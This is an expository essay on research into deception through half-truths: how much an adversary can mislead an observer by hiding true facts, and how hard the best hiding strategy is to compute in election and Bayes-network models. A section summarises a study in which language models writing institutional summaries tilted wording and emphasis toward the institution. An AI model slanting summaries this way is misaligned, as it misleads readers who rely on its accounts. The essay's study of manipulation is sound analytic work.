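# Yevgeniy Vorobeychik on deception through half-truths and the manipulation of beliefs

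## The question and the terms needed to follow it

A half-truth is a true account from which someone has left out facts in order to mislead. Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, has studied half-truths mathematically with Andrew Estornell, Sanmay Das and others. His related papers deal with elections in which an outsider changes who wins by changing how much each political issue counts. The question in most of this work is how far someone can mislead others without stating anything false, and how hard it is to compute the best way to do so.

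Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Deception through Half-Truths*, give two everyday examples of half-truths. An advertisement for a drug may omit the side effects. The owner of a Windows computer can let outsiders see that it has Apple's Safari browser but hide the operating system, so that an intruder takes the machine for a Mac. The second deception is defensive, and few people would object to it, but the mathematics is the same whether a fraudster or a network administrator is hiding the facts.

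### Lying and deceiving

The economist Joel Sobel, in *Lying and Deception in Games* (2020), distinguishes lying from deception, two words people often use interchangeably. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, whoever is listening. Deception depends on what the listener ends up believing, so identifying it requires a model of the listener. Roughly, a message deceives if it leaves the listener with beliefs further from the truth than some other message the speaker could have sent.

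Sobel treats a message as a claim that the true state of the world lies in some set of possibilities. If the true state is outside the set, the message is a lie. If it is inside, the message is true, and if the set contains nothing else, the message is the whole truth. A student who scored 21 out of 50 and reports "more than 20" is telling the truth. But a parent who considers every score from 21 to 50 equally likely now expects about 35, an error the student could have prevented by giving the number. Some people would call this a lie of omission; Sobel prefers "true, but not the whole truth". Conversely, a lie that the listener fully expects need not mislead anyone.

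The listener in Sobel's equilibrium analysis knows how speakers of each type behave and draws conclusions from what they leave unsaid. Even such a listener can be deceived when the speaker has private information. In the half-truths paper, Vorobeychik and his co-authors give the deceiver an easier target, an observer who does not suspect that anyone chose which facts to show. The observer, also called "the principal" in the papers, is the person or system that forms a belief from the visible facts.

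### The papers, their authors and the grant

Vorobeychik joined Washington University in 2018 after posts at Vanderbilt University and Sandia National Laboratories, and works on game theory, security and the ways in which attackers fool machine learning systems, according to the Washington University in St. Louis profile *Yevgeniy Vorobeychik*. Estornell was at the same university and is first author of two of the papers below. Das taught there until 2020 and has been at Virginia Tech since 2024, according to Virginia Tech's profile *Sanmay Das*. The papers differ in what they allow the adversary to change:

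- Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating Elections by Selecting Issues*, let an adversary pick which issues voters consider at all.
- The half-truths paper, from the AAAI artificial intelligence conference of 2020, has an adversary who hides facts from an observer trying to predict later events.
- Estornell, Das and colleagues (2020), in *Election Control by Manipulating Issue Significance*, written with Edith Elkind of Oxford, let an adversary raise or lower the weight of each issue.
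- Wu, Estornell and colleagues (2022), in *Manipulating Elections by Changing Voter Perceptions*, let an adversary change what voters believe about a candidate's positions.

The first three attacks falsify no facts. The fourth makes voters believe something false, for instance that a candidate who favors a tax opposes it. The paper on this fourth attack belongs with the others because it uses the same kind of election model and shows how closely a lie can resemble an omission.

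"True" here describes what voters believe about candidates and issues. The adversary's methods may still be dishonest, even if everything the adversary posts is accurate. For example, Estornell, Das, Elkind and Vorobeychik mention raising an issue's weight by using fake social media accounts to keep bringing it up.

All three election papers concern election control, the problem of making a chosen candidate win or lose by changing something about the election. Researchers traditionally used the term for tampering with an election's structure, such as by adding or removing candidates or voters. Wu and colleagues use it for any means of subverting an election, which is the more useful sense here.

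In 2019 Vorobeychik received a three-year grant of $368,178 from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) for this work. *Are outsiders influencing the issues we discuss before elections?*, a university news article by Miller, quoted him as saying that malicious parties can "make people think about certain issues and not others". He said people then focus on whatever is under discussion and neglect things that may matter to them as much or more. He also wanted to find out whether trusted information sources help, and how much.

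The grant's NSF abstract has wider aims, covering both the relative importance of issues and false impressions of where candidates stand, so the project included manipulation with and without falsehoods from the start. The abstract also includes protecting elections as the second half of the problem, though it does not mention trusted sources. The four papers concentrate on the attacker's half.

### How an observer updates a belief

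Bayesian updating is the standard rule for revising a probability when evidence arrives. One starts with a probability for each possibility (the prior), multiplies it by how likely the evidence would be if that possibility were true, and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior.

To put invented numbers on the Windows example, suppose a network has 80 Windows computers and 20 Macs, and that 18 of the Macs and 2 of the Windows computers have Safari. An intruder who knows these figures and picks a machine at random should give a 20% chance that it is a Mac. The intruder then learns that the machine has Safari. Since 18 of the 20 machines with Safari are Macs, the posterior probability that it is a Mac is 90%. If it is actually one of the two Windows computers with Safari, learning a true fact has cut the intruder's confidence in the right answer from 80% to 10%.

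The intruder was unlucky, but the calculation is correct as long as the operating system is missing by chance. Suppose instead that the owners of the two Windows machines with Safari always hide the operating system, while the owners of the 18 Macs with Safari hide it on only two of them. Four machines now show Safari and hide the operating system, and two of those are Macs, so the correct posterior probability of a Mac is 50%. An oblivious observer, who treats missing facts as missing by chance, stays at 90%. Such an observer can apply Bayes's rule correctly to the visible facts and still be wrong, because they don't consider why the other facts are hidden.

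### Elections as distances between points

The election papers use spatial voting, a model in which voters and candidates are points in a space of issues and each voter prefers the nearest candidate. Hotelling introduced the idea in economics and Downs applied it to voting, according to *Optimal Candidate Positioning in Multi-Issue Elections* (2025).

Lu and colleagues give an example with three issues: healthcare, environmental regulation and immigration. For each issue, 1 means support and 0 means opposition. Every voter wants universal health coverage and environmental regulation, and a slight majority, say 52 out of 100, wants to restrict immigration. The first candidate supports coverage, regulation and immigration, which is (1, 1, 1). The second opposes all three, which is (0, 0, 0). A voter who wants to restrict immigration is at (1, 1, 0), and so differs from the first candidate on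 one issue and from the second on two. The first candidate therefore wins all 100 votes. If the campaign covers only immigration, voters compare only the third coordinate, and the second candidate wins 52 to 48. The result changes even though no voter has changed their mind about any policy or heard anything untrue about either candidate.

Dropping two issues altogether is extreme, so the 2020 election paper used issue weights instead. An issue weight is how much an issue counts when a voter measures the distance to a candidate; the weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. If immigration has weight *w* in the same example, the voter at (1, 1, 0) is at distance *w* from the first candidate and 1 − *w* from the second, and switches to the second once *w* exceeds one half. The adversary can therefore change this vote while leaving healthcare and the environment in the debate, as long as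 together they count for less than immigration.

### Hard problems, and what "hard" promises

An adversary can try all seven possible selections from three issues, but 60 issues allow more than a billion billion. Computer scientists ask whether a cleverer method avoids trying every selection. They usually call a problem tractable if it can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For example, a method whose number of steps is the cube of the number of issues needs 216,000 steps for 60 issues.

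For many problems, nobody has found such a method. In the post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can quickly check a proposed list of 300 names by looking up all 44,850 pairs, but no one knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

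NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, as with the list of friends. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for all of them. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is NP-complete.

Researchers usually prove that a new problem is NP-hard by reduction, showing that any fast method for solving it would also solve a problem already known to be hard. Wu and colleagues do this for the attack that plants false beliefs, starting from issue selection, which Lu and colleagues had proved NP-complete even with two candidates and yes-or-no issues. A lie about an issue has the same effect as removing the issue. If two candidates disagree about everything, and voters come to believe that the first has adopted the second's position on taxation, taxation no longer separates the two, and people vote as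 though nobody had brought it up.

A fast method for finding lies that win the election, with a budget that allows lies about every issue but one, would also give a fast method for issue selection, and through it for every problem in NP. If the method is applied to an election where the task is to select issues, and it finds a winning set of lies, the issues without a lie form a winning selection.

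An adversary who cannot find the best attack may settle for a decent one. An approximation guarantee is a proof that an algorithm's answer is always within a stated factor of the best possible answer. Lu and colleagues proved one with a factor of 2 for an adversary who wants as many votes as possible in a two-candidate race with yes-or-no issues. A short counting argument shows where such a factor can come from. Suppose the best selection of issues would bring the favored candidate 600 of 1,000 votes. Each of those 600 voters agrees with the candidate on at least half of the selected issues, so on at least one of those issues, 300 or more of them agree with the candidate. Campaigning on that issue alone secures at least 300 votes, which is half of the best possible total, but a candidate with only 300 votes would lose heavily, so a guarantee about votes does not guarantee victory. For some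 problems, including the general version of the half-truth problem, even a much looser guarantee would imply that P equals NP.

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and whether P equals NP was still an open question when Fortnow wrote on December 3, 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of an algebraic analogue, the VP ≠ VNP conjecture, ten days earlier. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that researchers had regarded this as a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. The main question remains, so every hardness result about half-truths and elections is conditional: no polynomial-time method exists *if* P and NP differ. (The results for randomized algorithms rest on a similar assumption.)

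"NP-hard" also does not mean that the running time must grow exponentially. That would follow from a stronger conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow refers to an algorithm that refutes this hypothesis, though he expects the algorithm to have no practical use.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, which is the larger limitation for someone judging how exposed an election is. It rules out a method that is fast on every input, but it doesn't show that the inputs an adversary will face are hard. Fortnow observes in Computational Complexity's *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026) that algorithms for NP-complete problems have become much better, and that people who don't look for hard cases will rarely meet one they can't solve. When the problem is small, an ordinary computer can check every option.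 An adversary choosing among a dozen issues has only 4,095 selections to consider.

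## Measuring how far hidden facts can mislead an observer

Estornell and colleagues use a two-stage Bayes network to find out how wrong an observer can end up. In this model, the probabilities of later events depend on *n* earlier facts, each of them a yes or a no. The observer knows in advance how likely each "yes" is and how the later events depend on the facts. For example, the facts might be a candidate's promises and past votes, and the later events what the candidate does in office. The facts might also be which members of a social network have an infection today, and the later events who is infected next.

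The deception takes four steps:

1. Nature draws the facts, each independently of the others.
2. The adversary sees all of them and hides up to *k*. The hidden set is the mask, and *k* is the budget.
3. The observer sees the remaining facts and forecasts the later events, using the prior probability for every fact that is missing.
4. Nature draws the later events, with the probabilities that the full set of facts implies.

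The adversary cannot change the facts and knows no more about the future than the facts imply. The independence assumed in step 1 is a simplification, since in the Windows example the visible browser was evidence about the hidden operating system. Under independence, a visible fact carries no information about a hidden one, so an oblivious observer can only rely on the prior.

In an untargeted attack, the adversary tries to move the observer's forecast as far as possible, in any direction, from the one that all the facts would support. In a targeted attack, the adversary picks the mask that brings the observer closest to a particular forecast. For example, a rival who wants voters to have any wrong idea of what a candidate will do is making an untargeted attack, while the candidate's own staff, who want voters to expect a tax cut, are making a targeted one.

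For most of the paper, Estornell and colleagues measure the distance between the correct forecast and the observer's by imagining the later events drawn twice, once from each forecast. In the simplest version, the distance is the average number of events that come out differently. For a single event with correct probability *q* and believed probability *r*, this is *q*(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *q*). If the facts imply 10% and the mask leads the observer to believe 90%, the distance is 0.82. An observer who correctly believes 10% still scores 0.18, because two independent draws can differ by chance. If the correct probability is 50%, the distance is 0.5 whatever the observer believes. A distance therefore means little unless it is compared with the observer's score when nothing is hidden.

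### A thousand alarms

In the part titled "Half-Truth is as Good as a Lie", the paper's Theorem 2 shows that hiding facts can make an observer's belief as wrong as the distance measure allows. The proof constructs a family of networks in which this happens.

Each fact can be thought of as an alarm that is usually quiet and rings with probability log(*n*)/*n*, using the natural logarithm. Every later event depends on all the alarms in the same way. The correct forecast is A if none rang and B if at least one did. A and B can be as different as one likes. For instance, A could be that none of the later events will happen and B that all of them will.

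With 1,000 alarms, each has a 0.69% chance of ringing. On average about 7 ring, and the probability that at least one does is 0.999, so the correct forecast is almost always B. Suppose 7 ring, and the adversary hides those 7 and leaves the 993 quiet ones in view. The oblivious observer gives each missing alarm its usual 0.69% chance of having rung. The observer therefore puts the chance that none of the 7 rang at 0.9931^7, or about 95%, and is that sure of A when the truth is B.

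The adversary does even better in larger networks. Out of a million alarms, about 14 ring. If the adversary hides them, the observer is 99.98% sure that none rang, and this confidence approaches certainty as *n* grows. The theorem is about the average over all possible draws, so the adversary doesn't need a lucky one.

The probability log(*n*)/*n* is a compromise. If every alarm rang 10% of the time, the adversary would have to hide about 100 of them, and no observer would believe that 100 such alarms had all stayed quiet. If each rang with probability 1/*n*, none would ring in 37% of cases, leaving the adversary nothing to hide. At log(*n*)/*n*, some alarm almost always rings, but so few ring that their absence looks harmless.

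The printed proof lets the adversary hide up to all *n* facts, or any constant fraction of them. That sounds like a huge budget, but the construction barely uses it. With 1,000 alarms, more than 15 ring in fewer than 1% of cases, so a budget of 15 is nearly always enough. (The proof also has misprints. It gives the same condition for both forecasts, where one should require that no alarm rang. And if more alarms ring than the adversary can hide, the forecast should be B, not A.)

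The theorem proves that such networks exist, but not that they are typical. The alarm network is an extreme case, since one fact in a thousand can reverse every forecast. Suppose instead that the probability of a later event equals the share of alarms that rang. With 7 ringing, the correct probability is 0.7%, and hiding them lowers the observer's estimate to nearly zero, an error of less than one percentage point. An observer's exposure therefore depends partly on whether a few facts could settle the matter by themselves, as a drug's one fatal side effect might. The best mask is obvious in the alarm network, but finding it is generally a hard computational problem.

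### The observer who suspects nothing

Before looking, the observer in the alarm example was 99.9% sure that something would ring. Then 993 alarms were quiet, which happens by chance about once in a thousand times, and the only results missing were from the 7 alarms that could have changed the forecast. A careful observer would wonder whether this was chance.

Estornell and colleagues argue that there are many cases in which a rational Bayesian is oblivious to an adversary, though they admit that this seems puzzling. For example, when data on pending buy and sell orders became available, traders built machine learning methods to exploit the data, and many of these methods proved vulnerable to "spoofing", in which someone places fake orders to mislead other traders. In their other example, the standard self-driving packages Autoware and Apollo had few defenses as of 2020 against attacks that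 fool the software's perception, even though researchers had repeatedly demonstrated such attacks.

Both examples show that capable people build systems without allowing for an adversary. But in both, the adversary feeds the system false signals. The half-truth model assumes that an observer won't notice when a fact is missing, and neither example shows this.

Economists have a well-known reason to doubt that assumption. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analyzed sellers who can prove the quality of their goods but don't have to. A seller of the best goods will provide proof. Buyers then know that a silent seller doesn't have the best goods, so the seller of the next best gains by providing proof too. The same reasoning applies at each lower level of quality, leaving only the seller of the worst goods with no reason to speak. Buyers who follow this reasoning assume that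 a silent seller has the worst goods, so hiding a bad fact achieves nothing.

In the alarm example, a suspicious observer who knows that the adversary hides ringing alarms infers from 7 gaps that 7 alarms rang, and correctly forecasts B. The adversary could try to confuse this observer by also hiding 7 quiet alarms whenever none rang, but this hardly helps. The chance that exactly 7 ring is about 0.15, against 0.001 for none, so an observer who sees 7 gaps can still be more than 99% sure that alarms rang. The suspicious observer is therefore 99% sure of the correct forecast, whereas the oblivious observer was 95% sure of the wrong one when the same facts were hidden.

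The economists' argument assumes the buyer knows that the seller has the information. Ronald Dye relaxed this assumption in a 1985 model in which the sender may have nothing to report. Silence may then mean only that the sender has no information, so some senders can hide bad news by staying silent. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) points out that any disclosure in Dye's model proves the sender is holding nothing else back. A half-truth doesn't prove this, because the sender may be withholding other facts. The 2026 paper studies people who pass verifiable information from one generation to the next and may conceal the unfavorable parts. It finds that making communication easier makes them more selective about what they disclose.

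Comparing half-truths with Bayesian persuasion, a model that Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011, also shows how much depends on the observer's obliviousness. In that model, the receiver knows the sender's strategy exactly. In their best-known example, a judge starts out 30% sure that a defendant is guilty and convicts at 50% or more. The prosecutor chooses an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. A judge who knows this and hears incriminating evidence is 50% sure of guilt, and convicts. The judge reasons correctly, yet the prosecutor wins 60% of the cases when only 30% of the defendants are guilty.

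The prosecutor is more constrained than the half-truth adversary because the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy, and the beliefs of a receiver who knows the strategy must average out to the prior. The judge puts the probability of guilt at 50% in 60% of cases and at 0% in the rest, which averages to the prior of 30%. The alarm observer starts out 99.9% sure of an alarm and ends up at around 5% in nearly every case, which could not happen if the observer knew the adversary's strategy. An adversary can withhold information from a receiver who knows the strategy but cannot systematically mislead them, and on average they do no worse than someone who sees nothing. The construction behind Theorem 2 fails without an oblivious observer.

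Other models in which the receiver reasons about the sender support the same conclusion. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), the sender may run more experiments after a public one, and the receiver accounts for the sender's strategy when interpreting any disclosure. In *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception*, Zhang and Zhu (2018) even let the sender report falsely, for example by feeding a drone a false GPS position. They call the receiver deceivable over a range of true values if the sender gives the same report throughout that range. The receiver then knows only that the truth is in that range, and can investigate to narrow it down. A deceived receiver in their model is therefore uninformed, rather than confident and wrong as in the half-truths paper.

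### What people infer from missing facts

Experiments can test whether real observers are closer to the oblivious kind or the suspicious kind. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple version of the disclosure game in the laboratory. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. The receivers' guesses and stated beliefs suggested that many of them were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. The senders seemed to know this. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they thought receivers would do, and their expectations were right on average. A VoxEU column about this research concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

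In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) told participants exactly how facts would be hidden from them. A computer drew six numbers from the set 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating the average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the other numbers on the side of that guess, adding some from the other side if there were fewer than three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start. Anyone who had guessed "above" could therefore work out that every missing number was 50, 70 or 90, or 70 on average.

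In one round the first number was 150, and participants who guessed "above" then saw 110, 150 and 110. Counting the two missing numbers as 70 each gives the correct estimate of 110. An oblivious observer of the kind in the half-truths paper would give the missing numbers their prior average of 100 and arrive at 120. Someone who simply averages the visible numbers gets 130. The 74 participants who faced this problem estimated 119 on average. A control group of 38, who had the same information but saw a 70 on the screen in place of each missing number, estimated 110 on average.

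Over all eight rounds, the first group's estimates lay roughly halfway between the correct answer and the plain average of the visible numbers, but individuals differed widely. Enke classified the participants in three versions of the experiment by the rule that best fitted their answers. About 150 were not close to rational, and 51 of these ignored the missing numbers completely or almost completely. In follow-up experiments, most of those who were not rational seemed to average what they saw, which would make them more naive than the model's oblivious observer, who remembers that something is missing.

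Enke's results also suggest how to protect people. Participants who first did six practice rounds with feedback ignored the missing numbers as much as the others did. A short on-screen reminder to think about the numbers they could not see cut the neglect by about half. More complicated calculations made it worse, even when working out what was missing was no harder. These results suggest that people did not think of the missing numbers, rather than that they found them too difficult to deal with. The finding on feedback differs from that of Jin and colleagues, perhaps because six rounds are too few, or because in Jin and colleagues' game another person with something to gain withheld the information.

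Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) later studied the same neglect in an investment game where people could learn from the results of others. *Everyday Econometricians* reports strong evidence that players overlooked how those results had been selected.

### True stories about vaccines, and summaries by language models

Unlike participants in laboratory tasks, people reading news on social media aren't paid to be accurate or told the rules. A 2024 study by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand measured how accurate but misleading stories can affect these readers. According to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from an infectious disease research center at the University of Minnesota, the researchers showed thousands of people headlines from 130 vaccine-related stories and measured how each headline changed their intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine. They used the results to predict the effect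 of 13,206 links that circulated on Facebook in the United States between January and March 2021.

Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more harm per view, but received only 8.7 million views, or 0.3% of the total. Unflagged stories that implied vaccines were harmful received hundreds of millions of views. The researchers estimated that these unflagged stories lowered the intention to vaccinate by 2.28 percentage points per Facebook user, compared with 0.05 points for the flagged ones, a 46-fold difference.

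The most prominent example was a *Chicago Tribune* headline about a "healthy" doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. More than 50 million people in the US saw it on Facebook. The article made clear that authorities had not established a link between the vaccine and the death, according to Pulitzer Center's *A Field's Dilemmas* (2024), but many users would have seen only the headline. The researchers estimated that 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen such stories.

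The study measured intentions and extrapolated from them to vaccinations. There was not necessarily an adversary either, since newspapers may publish such a headline because it attracts readers. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Pulitzer Center that it isn't useful to call the *Tribune* story misinformation. Kate Starbird, who studies election rumors, said that disinformation campaigns often work by selectively amplifying news items, most or all of which can be true. This is closer to the half-truth model. The strongest lesson of the Facebook study is that a true story can spread without the limits the platform had placed on flagged falsehoods.

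Language models now summarize evidence for many people, and could hide facts for whoever deploys them. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, tested for this with 160 scenarios in fields such as finance and healthcare. Each scenario gave the model six facts to treat as true, three that supported an institution's goal and three that went against it. Twelve configurations of language models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4, wrote one neutral summary and one for an institution that wanted, for example, to increase enrollment. The instructions never asked the models to deceive.

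The models hardly left anything out. The largest shift toward favorable facts, in the small model Llama 3.1 8B, was about one fact in every eleven summaries, and GPT-5.4 showed none. The models had only six short facts to cover, so longer documents might give a different result. In every model, the wording became more favorable to the institution. For example, a cost of $8,900 might become "just $8,900". Good news also moved toward the front. The summaries that Giannouris and colleagues collected are therefore poor evidence that models hide facts, but better evidence that models change how much each fact seems to count, much as an adversary might change issue weights in an election.

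## Finding which facts to hide, and when that can be computed

In networks more complex than the alarm network, hiding one fact may achieve nothing unless the adversary also hides a second, and hiding a third may undo the effect. The difficulty of finding the best mask varies with how the later events depend on the facts. Estornell and colleagues start with networks in which this dependence can take any form, and end with ones in which each true fact adds a fixed amount to the probability of a later event, so the adversary can find the best mask just by sorting a list.

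### Choosing a mask by solving a formula

The proof of Theorem 3, which covers unrestricted networks, is a reduction from Boolean satisfiability. This is the problem of deciding whether a formula that combines true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not" is true for some assignment of values. Satisfiability is NP-complete, like the search for mutual friends on Facebook.

Estornell and colleagues turn a formula into a network by making each variable a fact. One later event happens exactly when the facts make the formula true, and the other later events never happen. All *n* facts are true, but each had a prior probability of only 1/2^(2*n*). An oblivious observer therefore takes the revealed facts as true and is almost certain that the hidden ones are false, so choosing a mask amounts to choosing an assignment.

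One example is the formula "exactly one of two facts is true". With two facts, each prior is 1/16. Both facts are true, so the formula is false and the correct probability of the event is 0.

| Hidden facts | Matching assignment | Observer's belief that the event will happen |
|---|---|---|
| None | true, true | 0 |
| First | false, true | 15/16, or about 0.94 |
| Second | true, false | 15/16, or about 0.94 |
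| Both | false, false | about 0.12 |

Hiding either fact misleads the observer almost completely, and hiding the other one as well undoes most of the damage.

The contrast is sharper with more facts. With 20, a mask that matches a satisfying assignment makes the observer more than 99.99999999% sure of the event. Any other mask leaves the observer's belief below one in a million. Now suppose an algorithm always came within a factor of 1,000 of the best mask. Whenever the formula had a solution, the algorithm would have to return a mask worth at least about 0.001, and only masks that match a solution are worth that much. Anyone could then read the solution off the mask. (If the formula is true when all the facts are true, the argument breaks down, so one checks that assignment first.)

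The gap between good and bad masks grows like 2^*n*, which eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n*. So unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within any polynomial factor of the best.

The proof depends on a construction in which the adversary's budget is large enough to hide any set of facts and the network has a short description, such as a formula. If the adversary could hide at most three of 100 facts, there would be only 166,751 masks to try. A table with the event's probability for every combination of 20 facts would have about a million rows, and anyone who read the whole table would find a solution if there was one.

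Using a randomized algorithm does not help the adversary. If an algorithm came within a polynomial factor of the optimum only 10% of the time, at least one of ten runs would succeed with a probability of about 65%. By Theorem 4, satisfiability and every other problem in NP would then belong to RP, the class of problems that fast randomized algorithms can solve without ever reporting a false solution. The same construction covers targeted attacks, with the target being a belief that the one uncertain event will happen.

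A faster algorithm for satisfiability would help an adversary who faces these particular networks. The algorithm OpenAI published in October 2026, which refutes the exponential time hypothesis, is still far from polynomial. Its exponent for *n* variables is roughly *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input.

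### When only the number of true facts matters

Many real dependencies are simpler than an arbitrary formula. In an additive network, the probability of a later event depends only on how many of the facts relevant to it are true. In Estornell and colleagues' example of social influence, each fact is whether a particular person likes a candidate, and someone's later opinion depends on how many of their friends like the candidate.

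Finding the best mask is still hard. The proof uses the densest *k*-subgraph problem, such as finding the *k* Facebook users with the most friendships among them. Each user becomes a fact, and each friendship becomes a later event that happens only if the facts for both friends are true. This time all the facts are false, although each was almost certain to be true beforehand. The observer rules out an event if either friend's fact is visible, but becomes almost sure it will happen if the adversary hides both. The best mask therefore hides the facts for the *k* users with the most friendships among them.

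Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find the best mask, even in sparse networks. According to *Finding large and small dense subgraphs*, Feige and Seltser proved that the densest *k*-subgraph problem is NP-complete even if nobody has more than three friends. By the reduction, finding the best mask is NP-hard even when each later event depends on two facts and each fact affects at most three events.

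An adversary might settle for nearly the best mask. A polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS) would find one within any chosen margin of the optimum, such as 1% or 0.01%, in polynomial time for each margin. Theorem 7 in the half-truths paper states that no PTAS exists unless P = NP, which is more than its proof establishes. The proof assumes that a PTAS for densest *k*-subgraph would imply P = NP, which nobody has proved. Laekhanukit, Manurangsi and Trabelsi (2026), in *A Note on Approximability of Densest At-Least-k-Subgraph*, write that nobody has shown that approximating this problem even within a factor of 1.001 is NP-hard.

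Khot (2004), in *Ruling Out PTAS for Graph Min-Bisection, Densest Subgraph and Bipartite Clique*, ruled out a PTAS under an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP, that for some fixed ε > 0, some problems in NP have no randomized algorithm that runs in time 2^(*n*^ε). If every problem in NP had an algorithm that took *n*^(log *n*) steps, P could still differ from NP, but Khot's assumption would be false. To be correct, Theorem 7 must use Khot's assumption instead of P ≠ NP. OpenAI's satisfiability algorithm is too slow to contradict Khot's assumption.

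Under another assumption, the additive problem is much harder than Theorem 7 suggests. Manurangsi (2016) originally relied on the exponential time hypothesis in *Almost-Polynomial Ratio Almost-ETH-Hardness of Approximating Densest k-Subgraph*, but in October 2026 replaced it with a weaker hypothesis that the new algorithm does not refute. If the weaker hypothesis holds, no polynomial-time algorithm for densest *k*-subgraph can guarantee an answer within a certain factor of the best, and this factor grows almost as fast as a power of *n*. The reduction in the half-truths paper extends this result to masks.

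OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026) doesn't repair Theorem 7. The conjecture implies limits on how well fast algorithms can approximate several other problems, but Manurangsi reports no such consequence for densest *k*-subgraph.

For distance measures other than the number of events that come out differently, Theorem 8 shows only that finding the exact best mask is NP-hard. This can offer little protection, because a nearly optimal mask may still be easy to find. For example, if the distance is the probability that at least one event comes out differently, hiding any two friends in the Facebook construction already brings it close to its maximum of 1.

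### Two algorithms and how they fail

Estornell and colleagues give an algorithm with a guarantee for additive networks that are also monotone, meaning that more true facts always push a given event's probability in the same direction. ("Exactly one fact is true" is additive but not monotone.) The algorithm builds a separate mask against each later event:

1. If the event's correct probability is below one half, try to raise the observer's estimate. Otherwise try to lower it.
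2. List the facts that stand in the way. For example, if true facts make the event more likely and the aim is to raise the estimate, list the false ones.
3. Hide facts from this list until the list or the budget runs out, starting with those whose actual values were least likely beforehand.

The algorithm then keeps the mask that produces the greatest distance over all events together. Each mask is the best possible for its own event. With *n* later events, no mask can achieve more than *n* times the greatest distance possible on a single event, so the algorithm reaches at least 1/*n* of the optimum.

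This is a weak guarantee. In the Facebook construction, the algorithm hides only two friends, because no other facts affect its target event. If the budget is 300 and the network contains 300 users who are all friends with each other, the best mask changes the forecast for 44,850 events, while the algorithm's mask changes it for one. For densest *k*-subgraph, the best algorithm that Manurangsi cites comes within a factor of about *n*^(1/4), or roughly 10 for 10,000 users, but it was designed for graphs, not for additive networks in general.

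The paper's other algorithm is a greedy one that hides one fact at a time, always the one that increases the distance most. It has no guarantee, and Estornell and colleagues construct networks on which it fails almost completely. In one example with ten facts and a budget of five, all the facts are false, though each had a 99% chance of being true. Each of the first five facts, if true, would add one percentage point to the probability of one later event. The other nine later events each happen only if all of the last five facts are true.

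The best mask hides the last five facts. The observer is then 95% sure that each of nine events will happen, though none will, for a total distance of about 8.6. But hiding only one of these facts gains nothing, because the observer still sees four false ones. Hiding one of the first five gains about 0.01, so the greedy algorithm uses its whole budget on those and ends up with 0.05. A deceiver has the same problem when several sources confirm an awkward fact, because suppressing one source achieves nothing unless the others are suppressed too.

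The algorithm with the guarantee finds the best mask here, because a mask against any one of the nine events works against them all. Estornell and colleagues therefore run both algorithms and keep the better mask. They compared this combination with each algorithm alone and with hiding facts at random. On random networks, both general and additive, the greedy algorithm was highly effective, so the combination did much better than the algorithm with the guarantee. On networks designed to defeat it, the greedy algorithm eventually did poorly, and the combination performed about as well as the algorithm with the guarantee.

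All of these networks were synthetic, so it is unclear whether the facts about a real candidate or drug are more like the random networks or the ones designed to make the greedy method perform badly. The comparison shows which method finds better masks, but it doesn't include the best possible mask, so it can't show how far short of it the adversary falls.

### When each fact adds a fixed amount

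In a linear network, each true fact adds a fixed weight to the probability of a later event. Suppose three facts have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and each has a prior of 0.5. The first two are false and the third is true, so the correct probability is 0.1. If the adversary hides the first fact, the observer counts it as half true and adds 0.6 × 0.5, which raises the belief to 0.4. Hiding the second fact adds 0.15 whether or not the first is hidden.

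In general, let a fact have weight *a*, prior *p* and actual value *x*, which is 1 if the fact is true and 0 if it is false. Hiding it moves the observer's belief by *a*(*p* − *x*), whatever else the adversary hides. The distance between the correct probability *q* and the belief *r* was *q*(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *q*), which equals *q* + *r*(1 − 2*q*). Moving the belief by some amount therefore changes the distance by that amount times 1 − 2*q*. Adding up over all later events *i*, the gain from hiding fact *j* is

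Σᵢ aᵢⱼ (pⱼ − xⱼ)(1 − 2qᵢ)

In the example, the gains are 0.24, 0.12 and −0.04. An adversary with a budget of two or three hides only the first two facts, because the third gain is negative. Since no gain depends on the rest of the mask, the best mask is easy to compute (Theorem 10). The adversary calculates each gain once, sorts them and hides the facts with the largest positive gains, up to *k* of them. The greedy algorithm finds the same mask. In a targeted attack, the target probability replaces *q*, and the adversary hides the facts with the most negative sums.

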